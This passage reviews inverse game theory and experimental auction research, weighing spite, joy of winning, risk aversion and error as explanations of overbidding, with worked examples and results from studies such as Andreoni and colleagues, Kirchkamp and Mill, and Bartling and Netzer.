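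Second-price auctions have the same problem. Suppose a selfish bidder always bids 100, the highest possible value, and her rival always bids 0. She gets the object for nothing, and he could win only by paying 100, so neither can gain by bidding differently. A learner that assumed only that the bidders were in Nash equilibrium could not tell from her extreme overbids whether she was selfish, spiteful or fond of winning.

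Errors can help here, as they did with a single bidder. If the rival sometimes bids 70 by mistake, a selfish bidder who has a value of 50 but bids 100 loses 20 each time he makes that mistake, so she has a reason to lower her bid.

Freihaut and Ramponi apply the same idea to the Stag Hunt, giving the two hunters precisions of 0.5 and 1. In the resulting QRE, they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. Given these figures, the precisions and the fact that the game is symmetric, a learner can recover that stag beats hare by 3 if the partner hunts stag, and that hare beats stag by 1 if he hunts hare. It can't recover the payoffs themselves, because adding 5 to everything a hunter gets when his partner chooses hare would leave his choices unchanged. By the same reasoning, a hunter could resent his partner's success without his choices showing it, provided that nothing he did affected that success.

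They also argue that errors leave only one equilibrium, so the learner needn't work out which one the players are in. That holds for these two hunters but not in general. If both had a precision of 5, there would be one QRE in which they almost always hunted stag and another in which each did so less than 1% of the time.

### What the average reward conceals

A player does not control what the others do, so her behaviour depends only on the average reward from each action, given how the others play. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the single-agent results can generally recover only this average. In an auction, the average can be too little to distinguish spite from joy of winning.

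Suppose a bidder who values the item at 50 chooses between bidding 50 and 67. Her rival bids his value, which is equally likely to be 40, 60 or 80. The table shows how much she gains by bidding 67 instead of 50.

| Rival's bid | Spiteful (α = 1) | Eager to win (w = 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 17 |
| 80 | 17 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.7 |

With the same λ, the two bidders would choose 67 equally often, even though the eager bidder gains from it only when she wins and the spiteful bidder only when she loses. The learner could tell the two apart if their rival changed how he bid. If he bid 80 half of the time and 40 or 60 a quarter of the time each, the average gain from bidding 67 would rise to 8.5 for the spiteful bidder and fall to 4.25 for the eager one. But the learner would have to know that the bidder had noticed the change. (These auctions are invented for illustration.)

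### What recent results can recover

The number of unknowns grows quickly in games. If two players have 10 possible bids each, there are 100 combinations, each with its own payoff. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* that the players' logit choices give only 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 equations. They therefore assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If the precision is known, the weights are identifiable if and only if d of the equations are independent, so at most 18 weights could be identified from one such game.

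In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) drop the assumption that the precision, λ, is known. Because the units of reward can't otherwise be separated from λ, they assume that the learner knows the overall size of the weights. They prove that the weights and λ are then both identifiable if the earlier condition holds and the players don't choose completely at random. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated weights still have the right proportions. In a simulation with 20 actions per player and 8 features, the proportions stayed accurate when the assumed size was between a tenth of the true size and ten times the true size.

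The right proportions would be enough for a bidder, since w and α are measured against her own money. But both results apply only to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain in utility is always the other's loss. Two selfish bidders don't play such a game, because the seller takes some of the money, but it becomes zero-sum if both have α = 1, since each then wants her own surplus minus the other's. A learner that applied either method to the second-price auction would therefore assume full spite before seeing any bids.

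Freihaut and Ramponi identify rewards up to an added constant in another special case. The game is again zero-sum, and each reward is assumed to be the sum of one term that depends on the first player's action and one that depends on the second's. Each action then contributes the same amount whatever the other player does, so a player's best choice doesn't depend on her beliefs about her opponent. An auction can't satisfy this assumption, because whether a bid of 67 wins depends on the rival's bid.

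Other researchers have set a weaker goal than recovering the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one, and finds that observing a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for that. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from social behaviour, takes as given what each agent expects the others to do. It then seeks rewards that make the observed actions seem better than the alternatives, and claims only that these rewards are compatible with the behaviour. For the bidder who might have α = 1 or α′ = 0.5, a method of this kind could return either value, depending on what it assumed the bidder believed about the others.

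Some methods do not assume that play has reached an equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) fits utilities so that the observed actions form an approximate equilibrium. As with a single bidder, preferring motives that make the choices nearly optimal favours explaining behaviour by spite rather than by error.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) assumes instead that players learn from experience until they do about as well as they would have with any single fixed action. An outsider pays them according to their actions and infers their utilities from how they react, which is closer to an experiment than to passive observation. The players don't need correct beliefs about one another, but they do have to learn well, so a bidder who keeps making the same mistake would still mislead the outsider.

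### Competitive drivers and mistaken ones

In psychology, a person's social value orientation is the weight she gives to other people's outcomes relative to her own. A negative weight is competitive and corresponds to a positive α. Estimating these weights could help researchers predict traffic, since considerate and competitive drivers behave differently when two lanes merge.

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) applies inverse game theory to simulated traffic. Each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner looks for weights that make the observed pairs of actions consistent with an equilibrium. If one of the features is the other driver's delay, its weight measures concern for that driver. Because the learner assumes equilibrium, it attributes the effects of any mistaken beliefs a driver has about the other to her preferences.

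An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A driver can push in or give way. Compared with giving way, pushing in saves her 3 seconds and costs the other driver 4 if he yields, but costs them both 10 if he doesn't. He yields 70% of the time. If she cares only about her own time, pushing in costs her 0.9 seconds on average, yet she does it on most occasions. At least three explanations are possible:

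- She is competitive, with α above 0.16.
- She likes getting ahead, and values it at more than 1.3 seconds.
- She cares only about her own time but thinks that he yields 80% of the time, in which case pushing in seems to save her 0.4 seconds.

An error of ten percentage points in her belief can explain her behaviour, whereas logit noise alone would make her push in less than half of the time. A learner that assumes equilibrium rules out such an error from the start and infers that the driver is competitive.

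Watching her in clearer situations might not help. Under all three explanations, she will push in if she can see that the other driver has stopped and, unless α is above 1, give way if she can see that he won't stop. Her motives affect what she does only when she is unsure about him, which is also when her beliefs matter.

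## What do bidders do when the auction rules or their knowledge of rivals change?

Unlike someone who only observes behaviour, an experimenter can assign bidders' values, change the auction rules and decide what each bidder learns about the others. When spite, joy of winning and error would lead to different responses to such a change, bidders' responses are evidence about which of them is influencing the bids.

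### How overbidding should change with value

In the model of Morgan and colleagues, as a spiteful bidder's value rises, she overbids less in a second-price sealed-bid auction but more in a first-price one, because there she and the rivals she might narrowly beat have more profit at stake. A constant joy of winning instead adds the same amount to every bid in both formats.

The table shows how much more each bidder bids than a selfish, risk-neutral bidder would, with one rival and values spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each cell gives the overbid in a first-price auction, then in a second-price auction.

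| Value | Spite (α = 1) | Joy of winning (w = 10) | Risk aversion (ρ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3, 27 | 10, 10 | 3, 0 |
| 50 | 8, 17 | 10, 10 | 8, 0 |
| 80 | 13, 7 | 10, 10 | 13, 0 |

Holt and Sherman fitted a straight line to the bids in their two-bidder first-price auctions. Selfish, risk-neutral bidders would produce a slope of 1/2 and an intercept of zero. Joy of winning would raise only the intercept, and spite would raise only the slope. The slope was 0.667 and the intercept was not significantly different from zero, as spite with α = 1 predicts.

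Morgan and colleagues treat this as evidence against joy of winning, but it isn't evidence against risk aversion, because a bidder with ρ = 1/2 bids along the same line. Joy of winning could also explain it if a bigger prize is more exciting to win. For example, a bidder whose joy equals a third of her value bids two-thirds of her value in this auction.

That reply would fail if the same people also bid in second-price auctions and overbid less as their values rose, because their joy of winning would then have to grow with value in one format and shrink with it in the other. More simply, Morgan and colleagues suggest checking whether the people who overbid most in one format also do so in the other. Spite should produce this correlation, while risk aversion should not. But people who enjoy winning would also overbid in both formats, so a positive correlation would not establish spite.

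### Giving bidders a hint about their rival

Overbidding in ordinary second-price auctions varies widely between experiments. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* cites one by Kagel and Levin in which 58 to 67% of bids exceeded value, and several others in which people bid roughly their value. Morgan and colleagues note that in at least one experiment the rules prohibited bidding above value. Varying one thing within an experiment and seeing whether the bids change is therefore more informative.

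It is useful to vary what bidders know about their rivals, because a selfish bidder in a second-price auction has no use for that information. In *Understanding Overbidding in Second Price Auctions*, Cooper and Fang (2006) gave bidders noisy signals, of varying accuracy, about their single rival's value, or let them buy such signals.

An invented example shows why the signals might separate spite from joy of winning. Suppose a bidder has a value of 50.

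- **The signal suggests that her rival's value is about 55.** She can beat him at a loss of about 5, so even a modest joy of winning makes this worthwhile. Spite gives her little reason to overbid, since she can take only about 5 from him and may end up buying the object herself.
- **The signal suggests that his value is about 90.** Beating him would cost her about 40, which is a lot to pay for a thrill. But she can bid 80 with little risk of winning, and so take 30 from him.

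Joy of winning should therefore produce small overbids against similar rivals, and spite should produce large overbids against much stronger ones. This prediction requires a modified joy of winning that depends on the rival, because a bidder with a constant w of 10 would bid 60 against either type.

In their 2006 working paper, Cooper and Fang reported that when bidders thought their rival's value was similar to their own, they were much more likely to overbid but less likely to overbid by a large amount. They concluded that a modified version of joy of winning fitted this pattern better than spite. Neither motive could explain all the data, so they argued that bounded rationality also played an important role. They also found that bidders differed considerably from one another.

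The published version, Cooper and Fang (2008), has the same title and still attributes small and medium overbids to a modified joy of winning. But large overbids were more likely when bidders believed that their opponent had a much higher value, and Cooper and Fang now describe these as consistent with spite. Someone who read only the working paper would think that the evidence favoured joy of winning over spite.

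Neither pattern fits a constant w. The small overbids are also hard to explain with a constant α, although spite could explain them if people resent a near-equal more than someone far ahead of them. That assumption would modify spite in the same way that Cooper and Fang modified joy of winning.

Error is a stronger alternative explanation for the large overbids. If the bidder with a value of 50 is sure that her rival will bid more than 80, every bid from 0 to 80 earns her nothing. The logit rule then makes bids of 20, 50 and 80 equally likely, even if she is selfish. One way to tell error from spite is therefore to check whether underbids also become more common. Error explains the small overbids less easily, because bidding 60 against a rival who will bid about 55 loses her money.

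### Who overbids when the values are known

In *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007) replaced the noisy signals with exact information. They ran two sessions of first-price auctions and two of second-price auctions, with 20 subjects in each. In each of 30 rounds, they put the subjects into new groups of four and gave everyone a whole-number value of up to 100, at 8 cents a unit.

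Each group then bid three times with the same values. In the first auction, subjects knew only their own value. In the second, the experimenters split the group into two pairs, and each subject also learned the value of the other person in the pair. In the third, everyone knew all four values. Subjects saw no results until they had bid in all three auctions, so only what the experimenters had told them changed between auctions.

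Here is how often subjects in the second-price sessions bid their value, overbid and underbid:

| Type of bid | Knew own value only | Knew one rival's value | Knew all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to value | 77% | 66% | 58% |
| Overbid, lower value in the pair | 14% | 32% | 27% |
| Overbid, higher value in the pair | 14% | 12% | 23% |
| Underbid | 9% | 12% | 17% |

Bidders with the lower value in their pair overbid more than twice as often once they knew it, while those with the higher value did not. In the third auction, some of the bidders with the higher value in their pair learned that someone in the other pair had a higher value than they did, and the share of them who overbid rose from 10% to 29%. Because Andreoni and colleagues compared the same people with the same values, the increase can't be due to weak bidders being more error-prone in general.

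A constant joy of winning does not predict this behaviour, because the value a bidder places on winning should not change when she learns that she is behind. Spite does predict it, because a bidder who knows that someone else will almost certainly win can raise the price without much risk. Subjects met new, anonymous rivals in every round, so they could not have been trying to weaken a future competitor.

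The size of the overbids also suggests spite. Among overbids by people who knew they had the second-highest value, 19% were one unit below the highest value, and another 17% were two to five units below it. One subject placed nearly all of his overbids one unit below it. In an open-ended questionnaire, 24 of the 40 second-price subjects said that they overbid, and half of those volunteered that they did it to reduce the winner's earnings.

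Joy of winning could explain more of these overbids than the 10% maximum that Andreoni and colleagues give. They base that limit on the share of overbids above the leader's value, but joy of winning can also produce overbids below it. For example, a bidder with a value of 50 and a constant w of 10 bids 60 against everyone, including a leader with a value of 90, without any spite. About 45% of the overbids were at least six units below the leader's value, and some of these could come from joy of winning. The rise in overbidding when people learned they were behind is better evidence against joy of winning.

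Bidders may also be more careless in this situation, but carelessness doesn't explain the cluster of bids just below the leader's value. A selfish bidder with a value of 50 who knows that the leader will bid 90 earns nothing whatever she bids below 90, so she has no reason to be careful. Underbidding by the people with the lower value in their pair rose from 9% to 15% and then 18%, as we would expect if they were careless. But if she picked at random among the 39 possible overbids from 51 to 89, she would choose 89 only 2.6% of the time.

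Andreoni and colleagues expected mistakes to fade with experience. Underbids did become less common in the last ten rounds, but overbids mostly did not. The persistence of overbids is weaker evidence for spite than it seems, because someone who overbids against a much stronger rival rarely loses money by it and so may never get the feedback that would correct her.

They also found that when bidders knew all four values, those with the second-highest value bid 0.20 more for each extra unit of the highest value. For bidders with the third- and fourth-highest values, who were unlikely to set the price, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.07, neither significantly different from zero. Spite would produce this pattern, but the difference between 0.20 and 0.10 is smaller than its standard error.

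Even if all the clustered overbids were spiteful, we could not estimate α from them. The experiment made spite easier to detect by making it almost free, so it can't show how much people would pay for it.

### The same information in a first-price auction

The first-price sessions test how strong the spite was, because a losing bid in them doesn't affect what the winner pays. A bidder can hurt the leader only by threatening to outbid him, and must be willing to carry out the threat at a loss.

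Andreoni and colleagues derived what selfish, risk-neutral bidders would do. With no information about their rivals, such bidders bid 3/4 of their value. A bidder who knows she has the higher value in her pair bids the greater of 2/3 of her own value and the other person's full value. When everyone knows all the values, the bidder with the highest value bids the second-highest value, or one unit more.

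The subjects came close to this. They bid about 0.79 of their value with no information, against a prediction of 0.75. Those with the higher value in a pair bid about 0.70 of their own value when the other person's value was too low to matter, against a prediction of 0.67. When the other person's value did matter, they bid almost exactly that amount. People overbid mainly when they were uncertain about their rivals. Andreoni and colleagues took this as support for risk aversion over joy of winning, because joy of winning should have raised bids in all three auctions.

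The comparison can also test for spite, although Andreoni and colleagues don't use it that way. By Morgan and colleagues' formulas, a bid of 0.79 of value in a four-bidder auction fits either risk aversion with ρ = 0.8 or spite with α = 0.25. Suppose everyone knows that the two highest values are 90 and 50. A risk-averse bidder with a value of 90 bids 50 or 51, since he faces no risk. But if the bidder with a value of 50 has α = 0.25, she would rather buy at a loss than let him have the object for less than 58. At a price of 58, she would lose 8 by winning, and his profit of 32 would lower her utility by 8 if he won. He should therefore bid about 58.

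In the experiment, 61% of leaders bid the second-highest value or one unit more, and 27% bid higher. Most leaders evidently did not expect their rivals to be this spiteful, and only 8% of the people in second place bid more than their own value.

The seller's revenue changed in a similar way. When subjects knew only their own values, the average price was higher in the first-price auction (63.3) than in the second-price auction (56.3), as risk aversion predicts. Spite predicts the reverse order, which appeared when subjects knew everyone's values and the prices were 58.8 and 60.7. This second gap is small, and different people took part in the two formats, so it is only weak evidence of spite.

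A defender of spite could accept all of this and defend only the mild form, in which people harm a rival only when it costs them nothing. That would explain why spite appeared in the second-price auction, where bidders who knew the leader's value could harm the leader at almost no cost, and not in the first-price auction. But it would give up the claim that α explains overbidding in both formats, which was the main attraction of Morgan and colleagues' model.

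### Watching the price rise

In an ascending auction, the price climbs until only one bidder remains. Morgan and colleagues cite evidence from Kagel, Harstad and Levin that people overbid much less in this format than in a sealed-bid second-price auction. One explanation is that bidders notice mistakes more easily because they can see the price pass their value.

In Morgan and colleagues' model, a spiteful bidder has no reason to stay in beyond her value while three or more bidders remain, because dropping out doesn't set the price. Only the last two overbid. If there are only two bidders from the start, the model predicts the same bids in both formats, so a two-bidder experiment can test whether something other than constant spite is involved.

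*Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* reports such an experiment, with 84 students at Shinshu University in Japan. In one condition, both bidders knew that one of them had a value of 700 yen and the other 800. In the other, each knew only their own value, which was equally likely to be any amount between 500 and 800. All subjects bid in sealed-bid auctions with known values, and 48 also bid in ascending auctions and with unknown values.

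In the sealed-bid auctions where bidders knew each other's values, the bidder with the lower value overbid 47% of the time and the bidder with the higher value overbid 20% of the time. When bidders didn't know each other's values, bids were within 1% of value on average, and the bidder with the lower value overbid no more often than the other.

Bidders again overbid more when they knew they were behind, which a constant joy of winning does not predict. Constant spite is also hard to reconcile with the bids, because it predicts overbidding even when bidders don't know their rivals' values. With α = 1, a bidder with a value of 600 should have bid about 667. Average bids within 1% of value would limit α to about 0.05.

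The paper attributes the difference to reciprocity, since its model of retaliating bidders predicts truthful bids when nobody knows who is ahead. But someone who preferred constant spite as the explanation could answer that an α of 0.05 is enough to produce the difference. If a bidder with a value of 700 is certain that her rival will bid 800, bidding 790 instead of 700 costs her nothing and makes him pay 90 more.

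But if he might bid 750 instead, a bid of 790 could leave her with a loss of 50. With α = 0.05, she should bid 790 rather than 700 only if she is at least 91% sure that he will bid 800. People with the higher value overbid 20% of the time and underbid more often than that, so she would have been wrong to be that sure.

The comparison with the ascending auction was meant to test reciprocity. As the price climbs past 700, the person with the higher value can see that his rival is staying in to hurt him. He can retaliate by dropping out and leaving her with the object at a loss, so she should not push as far. The results depend on which overbids one counts:

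| Bid by the person with a value of 700 | Sealed bid | Ascending |
|---|---|---|
| Above 700 | 49% | 58% |
| 750 or more | 34% | 22% |

(These estimates allow for auctions in which the person with the higher value dropped out first, which hides how far the other would have gone.)

Large overbids were less common in the ascending auction, as the reciprocity model predicts, but overbids overall were not. Simple confusion about the sealed-bid rules does not easily explain this pattern either, since 22% of bidders in the ascending auction stayed in until the price was at least 50 yen above their value. Smaller overbids are weaker evidence because the price rose in steps of 10 yen, so a bidder who dropped out at the first price above her value would still count as an overbidder.

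Evidence for the retaliation itself is weak. People with the higher value did not bid significantly less when values were known than when they were unknown. People with the lower value bid about 25 yen more when values were known, but only among the 39 subjects who had overbid at least half the time in that position. The experimenters selected these subjects because they overbid when values were known, so these subjects would tend to bid more in that condition even if the information had no effect.

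With this design, subjects may also have overbid to make money rather than out of spite. In some periods they faced the same rival 6 to 10 times in a row, and overbidding was more common in these fixed pairs. A bidder might have raised the price in one auction to persuade her rival to share the profits in later ones, and the experimenters did notice some openly collusive bids.

### Measuring spite before the auction

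All these experiments infer spite from the bids it is supposed to explain. *Spite vs. risk* (Kirchkamp and Mill, 2019) measured spite separately and then checked whether spiteful people bid differently.

They used a first-price auction and a second-price all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but both bidders pay the lower bid. The all-pay auction resembles a lawsuit or a fight between animals, where both sides keep spending until one gives up. In this auction, spite raises bids and risk aversion lowers them, at least for most values. Raising a losing bid costs both bidders the same amount, and for a spiteful bidder, her rival's loss partly makes up for her own. A risk-averse bidder bids less because she dislikes the risk of paying and getting nothing.

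The table gives the equilibrium bids for two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 100. Kirchkamp and Mill represent risk aversion by a number r, where a lower r means more aversion. The column for joy of winning is not in their paper but follows from adding w to the value of the prize.

| Value | Selfish, risk-neutral | Spite (α = 0.5) | Risk aversion (r = 25) | Joy of winning (w = 38) |
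|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 46 | 11 | 46 |
| 80 | 81 | 143 | 32 | 142 |
| 99 | 362 | 283 | 105 | 537 |

Bids can exceed the value of the prize because the winner pays only the lower bid, and a bidder with a value of 99 expects to win. Spite lowers bids at the very top of the value range, because a rival who wins at a price above his value makes a loss, and a spiteful bidder is less eager to prevent that loss.

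The experiment had 244 participants at the University of Jena, 138 in the all-pay auction and 106 in the first-price one. Kirchkamp and Mill measured their attitudes to risk with a standard set of choices between lotteries, and their spite in three ways:

- A questionnaire asked how far they agreed with 17 statements, such as one about deliberately taking longer at a checkout because the next person seemed impatient.
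- After a second-price auction, losers could raise their bid towards the winner's, which reduced the winner's profit without changing who won.
- In six choices between ways of dividing money, they could reduce another person's payment, sometimes at a cost to themselves.

These measures agreed poorly. The correlation between the two behavioural tasks was 0.14, and neither task correlated significantly with the questionnaire. Kirchkamp and Mill standardised the three scores and added them together, which they describe as a pragmatic solution.

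In the all-pay auction, people bid more than predicted for selfish, risk-neutral bidders, except at high values. A model with spite fitted the bids significantly better than one without it, and the best-fitting α was 0.66. Adding risk aversion didn't improve the fit at all. In separate measures of spite and risk aversion, participants whose combined spite score was one unit higher overbid by 3.7 points more on average. More risk-averse people bid less, as the theory predicts.

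Spite and risk aversion necessarily fit the average bids in the first-price auction equally well. But neither a person's measured spite nor their measured risk aversion predicted how much they overbid on average. Kirchkamp and Mill also looked at how bids rose with value. More risk-averse people had steeper bid functions, as predicted, but more spiteful people had slightly flatter ones, the opposite of what Morgan and colleagues' model implies. Poor measures of spite could explain this result, although the same combined score did predict bids in the all-pay auction.

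Changing the format therefore gave strong evidence against risk aversion as the main cause of overbidding in the all-pay auction, but it did much less to separate spite from joy of winning. In the table, α = 0.5 and w = 38 predict almost the same bids at values of 50 and 80. The predictions differ at the highest values, where joy of winning predicts even more overbidding but participants underbid. However, the selfish prediction rises without limit as the value approaches 100, so almost anyone would bid below it there. The best evidence for spite over joy of winning is that the spite score predicted bids even after Kirchkamp and Mill controlled for a separate questionnaire on rivalry.

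Error also contributed to the overbidding in the all-pay auction. The overbidding fell by about 0.4 points per round, or nearly 6 points over the 15 rounds, which suggests that participants were learning. Kirchkamp and Mill also acknowledge that they could not assign spite at random, so some other trait might explain both the spite scores and the bids.

The participants' choices about dividing money raise a further doubt about the estimate of 0.66. In one of the six choices, a participant could keep 100 points and leave 100 for the other person, or go as far as keeping 85 and leaving 70. A participant who chose 85 and 70 would give up 15 points to take 30 from the other person, so anyone with α above 0.5 should prefer it. Yet only 12% of participants paid anything to reduce the other person's payment in any of the choices. Either the α estimated from the bids includes some joy of winning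 or error, or competing in an auction makes people more spiteful than dividing money does. In the second case α isn't a fixed trait, and an estimate from one kind of auction may not help much to predict what the same person would do elsewhere.

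## What remains when the human rival, the prize or the confusion is removed?

Kirchkamp and Mill measured how spiteful their participants were, but they couldn't remove the spite. Other experimenters have tried to do roughly that by changing the auction so that one motive can't affect bids, then seeing how much overbidding remains.

One way to remove the human rival is to replace the rival with a random number. *A comparison of reward processing during Becker–DeGroot–Marschak and Vickrey auctions* notes that this is the only difference between a Vickrey auction and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure, which economists often use to measure what people will pay for something. In both, the best bid is the bidder's value. But a random number earns no profit for the bidder to resent, so α should stop affecting her bid.

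An experimenter can also make the prize worthless, so that only non-monetary reasons to win remain, or make the task easier, which should reduce mistakes. Few of these changes affect just one motive:

| Change | Spite | Joy of winning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer replaces the rival | Has no target | Remains, unless only beating a person counts | Remains |
| The prize is worth nothing | Has no prize money to take from the rival | Remains | Remains |
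| New rules stop her bid from affecting the rival's payoff | Has no effect | Remains | May change with the rules |
| The experimenter does the calculation for her | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |

### Beating a person and beating a computer

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only an estimate of its value. Suppose five bidders' estimates are each equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 of the true value. The highest estimate will be about 6.7 too high on average, so a bidder who trusts her own estimate tends to win when she has overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, and usually attribute it to the difficulty of working out how far to lower one's bid.

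In *The value of victory*, van den Bos, Li and colleagues (2008) had people bid against computers and against other people. Bids approached the rational prediction when the opponents were computers, but participants still overbid against people, even when the experimenters had done the calculation for them. Difficulty with the calculation can't easily explain that overbidding, and van den Bos and colleagues concluded that people value victories over humans but not over computers.

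Someone who bids 5 too much against people and nothing extra against computers may get 5 units of pleasure from beating a person, or she may be spiteful and dislike seeing another person profit. Replacing the human rivals with computers removes both motives, so the comparison can't tell them apart. It can also change her beliefs about how her rivals will bid, which affect her best bid in a common-value auction.

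Human rivals can also affect what a bidder thinks an object is worth. *Competition strength influences individual preferences in an auction game* points out that a bidder who is unsure of an object's value, as with a work of art, may treat other people's bids as information about it. Apparent overbidding could then reflect a higher valuation. This is one reason to prefer experiments with assigned private values.

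*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) provides evidence against a purely social explanation of overbidding. It compares common-value auctions with strategically equivalent auctions in which bidders are uncertain about a probability instead of a value. For example, one auction might sell a jar holding an unknown sum of up to 100, and the other a ticket with an unknown chance of paying 100. Subjects overbid substantially in the common-value auctions, but their bids in the common-probability auctions were consistent with Nash equilibrium. The paper attributes the difference to how subjects estimated the object's value, not to how they bid once they had an estimate. A wish to beat or harm the other bidders should have raised bids in both auctions.

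Misjudged values can't fully explain the overbidding either, since van den Bos and colleagues' participants overbid against people even when they no longer had to do the calculation. Perhaps both causes matter, and their importance depends on the task.

Another approach is to vary how much the competition matters to people. *Pyrrhic victories* reports that participants bid higher in a setting built around the Stanford-Berkeley rivalry than in a control setting. The evidence is modest, because the difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Both groups learned to bid closer to the optimum at similar rates, so some of the early overbidding was probably error. The rivalry could make people keener to win or keener to see the other side lose, so this design doesn't separate those motives.

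### An auction in which spite has no effect

To separate them, Björn Bartling and Nick Netzer looked for an auction in which a bidder can't affect her rival's payoff as long as the rival bids his value. *An Externality-Robust Auction* derives one that corresponds to the "Santa Claus auction" Riley and Samuelson described in 1981. Riley and Samuelson didn't examine how it works when bidders care about one another's payoffs. The highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, but every bidder also receives a bonus that depends only on their own bid. With two bidders and values between 1 and 100, a bid of 50 earns a bonus of 12.25 and a bid of 80 earns 31.6.

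The bonus for a bid b is roughly b²/200. Against a rival who bids his value, a selfish bidder with a value of v wins with probability b/100, so her expected payoff is

**(v − b) × b/100 + b²/200 = (vb − b²/2)/100**

This is highest when b = v, so she should bid her value. If her rival has a value of 80 and also bids his value, he makes no profit from winning, because he pays what the object is worth to him. He gets 31.6 whatever she does. In a second-price auction, raising her bid from 50 to 67 would have cost him 17.

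Joy of winning still affects her bid, because adding w to v in the formula moves the best bid to v + w, just as in a second-price auction. The cost of a mistake also hardly changes. A bidder with a value of 50 still loses about 1.4 on average by bidding 67. Bartling and Netzer's paper doesn't include these comparisons of joy and error. So if people overbid in the second-price auction but not in this one, spite is a natural explanation.

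Bartling and Netzer tested this in Zurich with 272 subjects, who each bid in 24 rounds of one auction. Some bid against another person, and others against a computer that reused the bids of earlier human subjects. The computer's bids therefore had the same distribution as the human ones. These were the average overbids, in points:

| Auction | Against a person | Against a computer |
|---|---|---|
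| Second-price | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Externality-robust | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Overbidding in the second-price auction fell by 3.2 points when a computer replaced the human rival. If bids fell because people enjoy beating humans, they should also have fallen in the externality-robust auction, but they did not. Bartling and Netzer therefore attribute the drop to spite. If everyone is equally spiteful, Morgan and colleagues' formula gives an α of about 0.07 for a drop of this size, far below the 0.66 that Kirchkamp and Mill estimated from their all-pay auction.

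This is probably the best evidence for spite from any removal experiment, but changing the auction also makes one mistake less tempting. Georganas and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that people overbid in second-price auctions because a higher bid seems to improve their chances at no real cost, since they pay someone else's bid. In the externality-robust auction, the winner pays her own bid, so this illusion should be much weaker. The difference of 5.5 points between the two auctions with human rivals could therefore partly reflect this mistake as well as spite. Bids were also more scattered in the externality-robust auction, which makes a small effect of joy of winning harder to detect.

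Overbidding of 1.9 points remained in the second-price auction when subjects faced the computer. This may come from error or from a joy of winning that doesn't require a human opponent. Subjects may also have reacted to the computer partly as if it were a person, especially since they knew that its numbers were people's bids from an earlier auction. If so, the drop of 3.2 points would understate the effect of social motives.

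Bartling and Netzer also tested their subjects' abstract reasoning. In the second-price auction against people, subjects overbid by about 1.7 points less for each extra puzzle they solved, but against computers the relationship was weak and not significant. Low scorers might overbid more against people because they make more mistakes, but they might also be more spiteful. In support of spite, Bartling and Netzer argue that the auction is no harder against a person than against a computer, and that other studies have found that people with higher scores cooperate more.

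They add that confusion should produce underbids as well as overbids, but low scores were associated only with overbids. This argument counts against random error but not systematic error.

### Competing for nothing

After the auctions, the Zurich subjects played a contest that Roman Sheremeta introduced in 2010 to measure joy of winning. Each received 20 points and could spend any number of them. A computer then drew a whole number from 0 to 20, and the subject won if she had spent more than that number. There was no prize for winning, and she lost whatever she spent.

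Subjects spent about 8 points on average, worth 0.80 Swiss francs, and only about 30% spent nothing. Spite can't explain the spending, since no rival could gain or lose. A fixed joy of winning, w, doesn't explain most of it either. Each extra point raises the chance of winning by 1/21, so a subject should spend all 20 points if w is above 21 points and nothing otherwise. (This calculation is not Bartling and Netzer's, and it ignores any aversion to risk over such small sums.) About 7% spent everything, and more than 60% chose an amount in between.

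Bartling and Netzer acknowledge that some of those subjects may have misunderstood the contest, and people with lower reasoning scores spent slightly more. Others may have spent a few points because they had been given a task and doing nothing seemed dull. The amount spent is therefore a noisy measure of w. In the auctions, it significantly predicted overbidding only when subjects bid against computers.

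A similar contest against people produced similar results. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, had 144 students compete for prizes and then for a prize of zero. Almost 60% paid to put in some effort in the zero-prize contest. But the cost rose with the square of effort, so the 23% of subjects who chose an effort between 0.1 and 10 paid at most 2.5 cents.

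The 15 students who put in the most effort when there was no prize also put in more when there was one, averaging about 9 units above the others on a scale from 0 to 100. This suggests that the contest without a prize measures something stable about a person, but it may not be joy of winning. One of the three contests with a prize had no winner, because the two contestants shared the prize in proportion to their performance. The same 15 students put in about 9 units more there too. They may have counted a larger share as a victory, or simply liked choosing high numbers.

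Joy of winning, measured this way, also explains only a little of the excess effort. When the chance of winning the whole prize depended on relative performance, students' effort exceeded the equilibrium by 15 to 17 units on average. Cason and colleagues estimate that each additional unit of effort for a zero prize was associated with 0.13 more units of effort in this contest. Average effort for a zero prize was roughly 18 units, which would account for only 2 or 3 of the excess units. A noisy measure makes such estimates too small, so the true contribution may be larger.

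### Paying to take part

People who bid as if they enjoy winning may instead be afraid of losing. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* describes an experiment by Delgado and colleagues in which participants played an auction against a person and a lottery against a computer. Losing the auction reduced activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, relative to the lottery. The researchers suggested that fear of losing a social competition might cause overbidding.

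Bids alone can't separate joy of winning from pain of losing. A bidder who gains 10 units of pleasure from winning and one who suffers 10 units of pain from losing both bid as if winning were worth 10 more. But the first is more willing to enter the auction. Suppose each has a value of 60 and one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Both bid 70, win 70% of the time and expect to earn 17.5 in money. The first also expects 7 units of pleasure, so she would pay up to 24.5 to enter. The second expects 3 units of pain, so she would pay only up to 14.5. A selfish bidder would bid 60 and pay up to 18 to enter.

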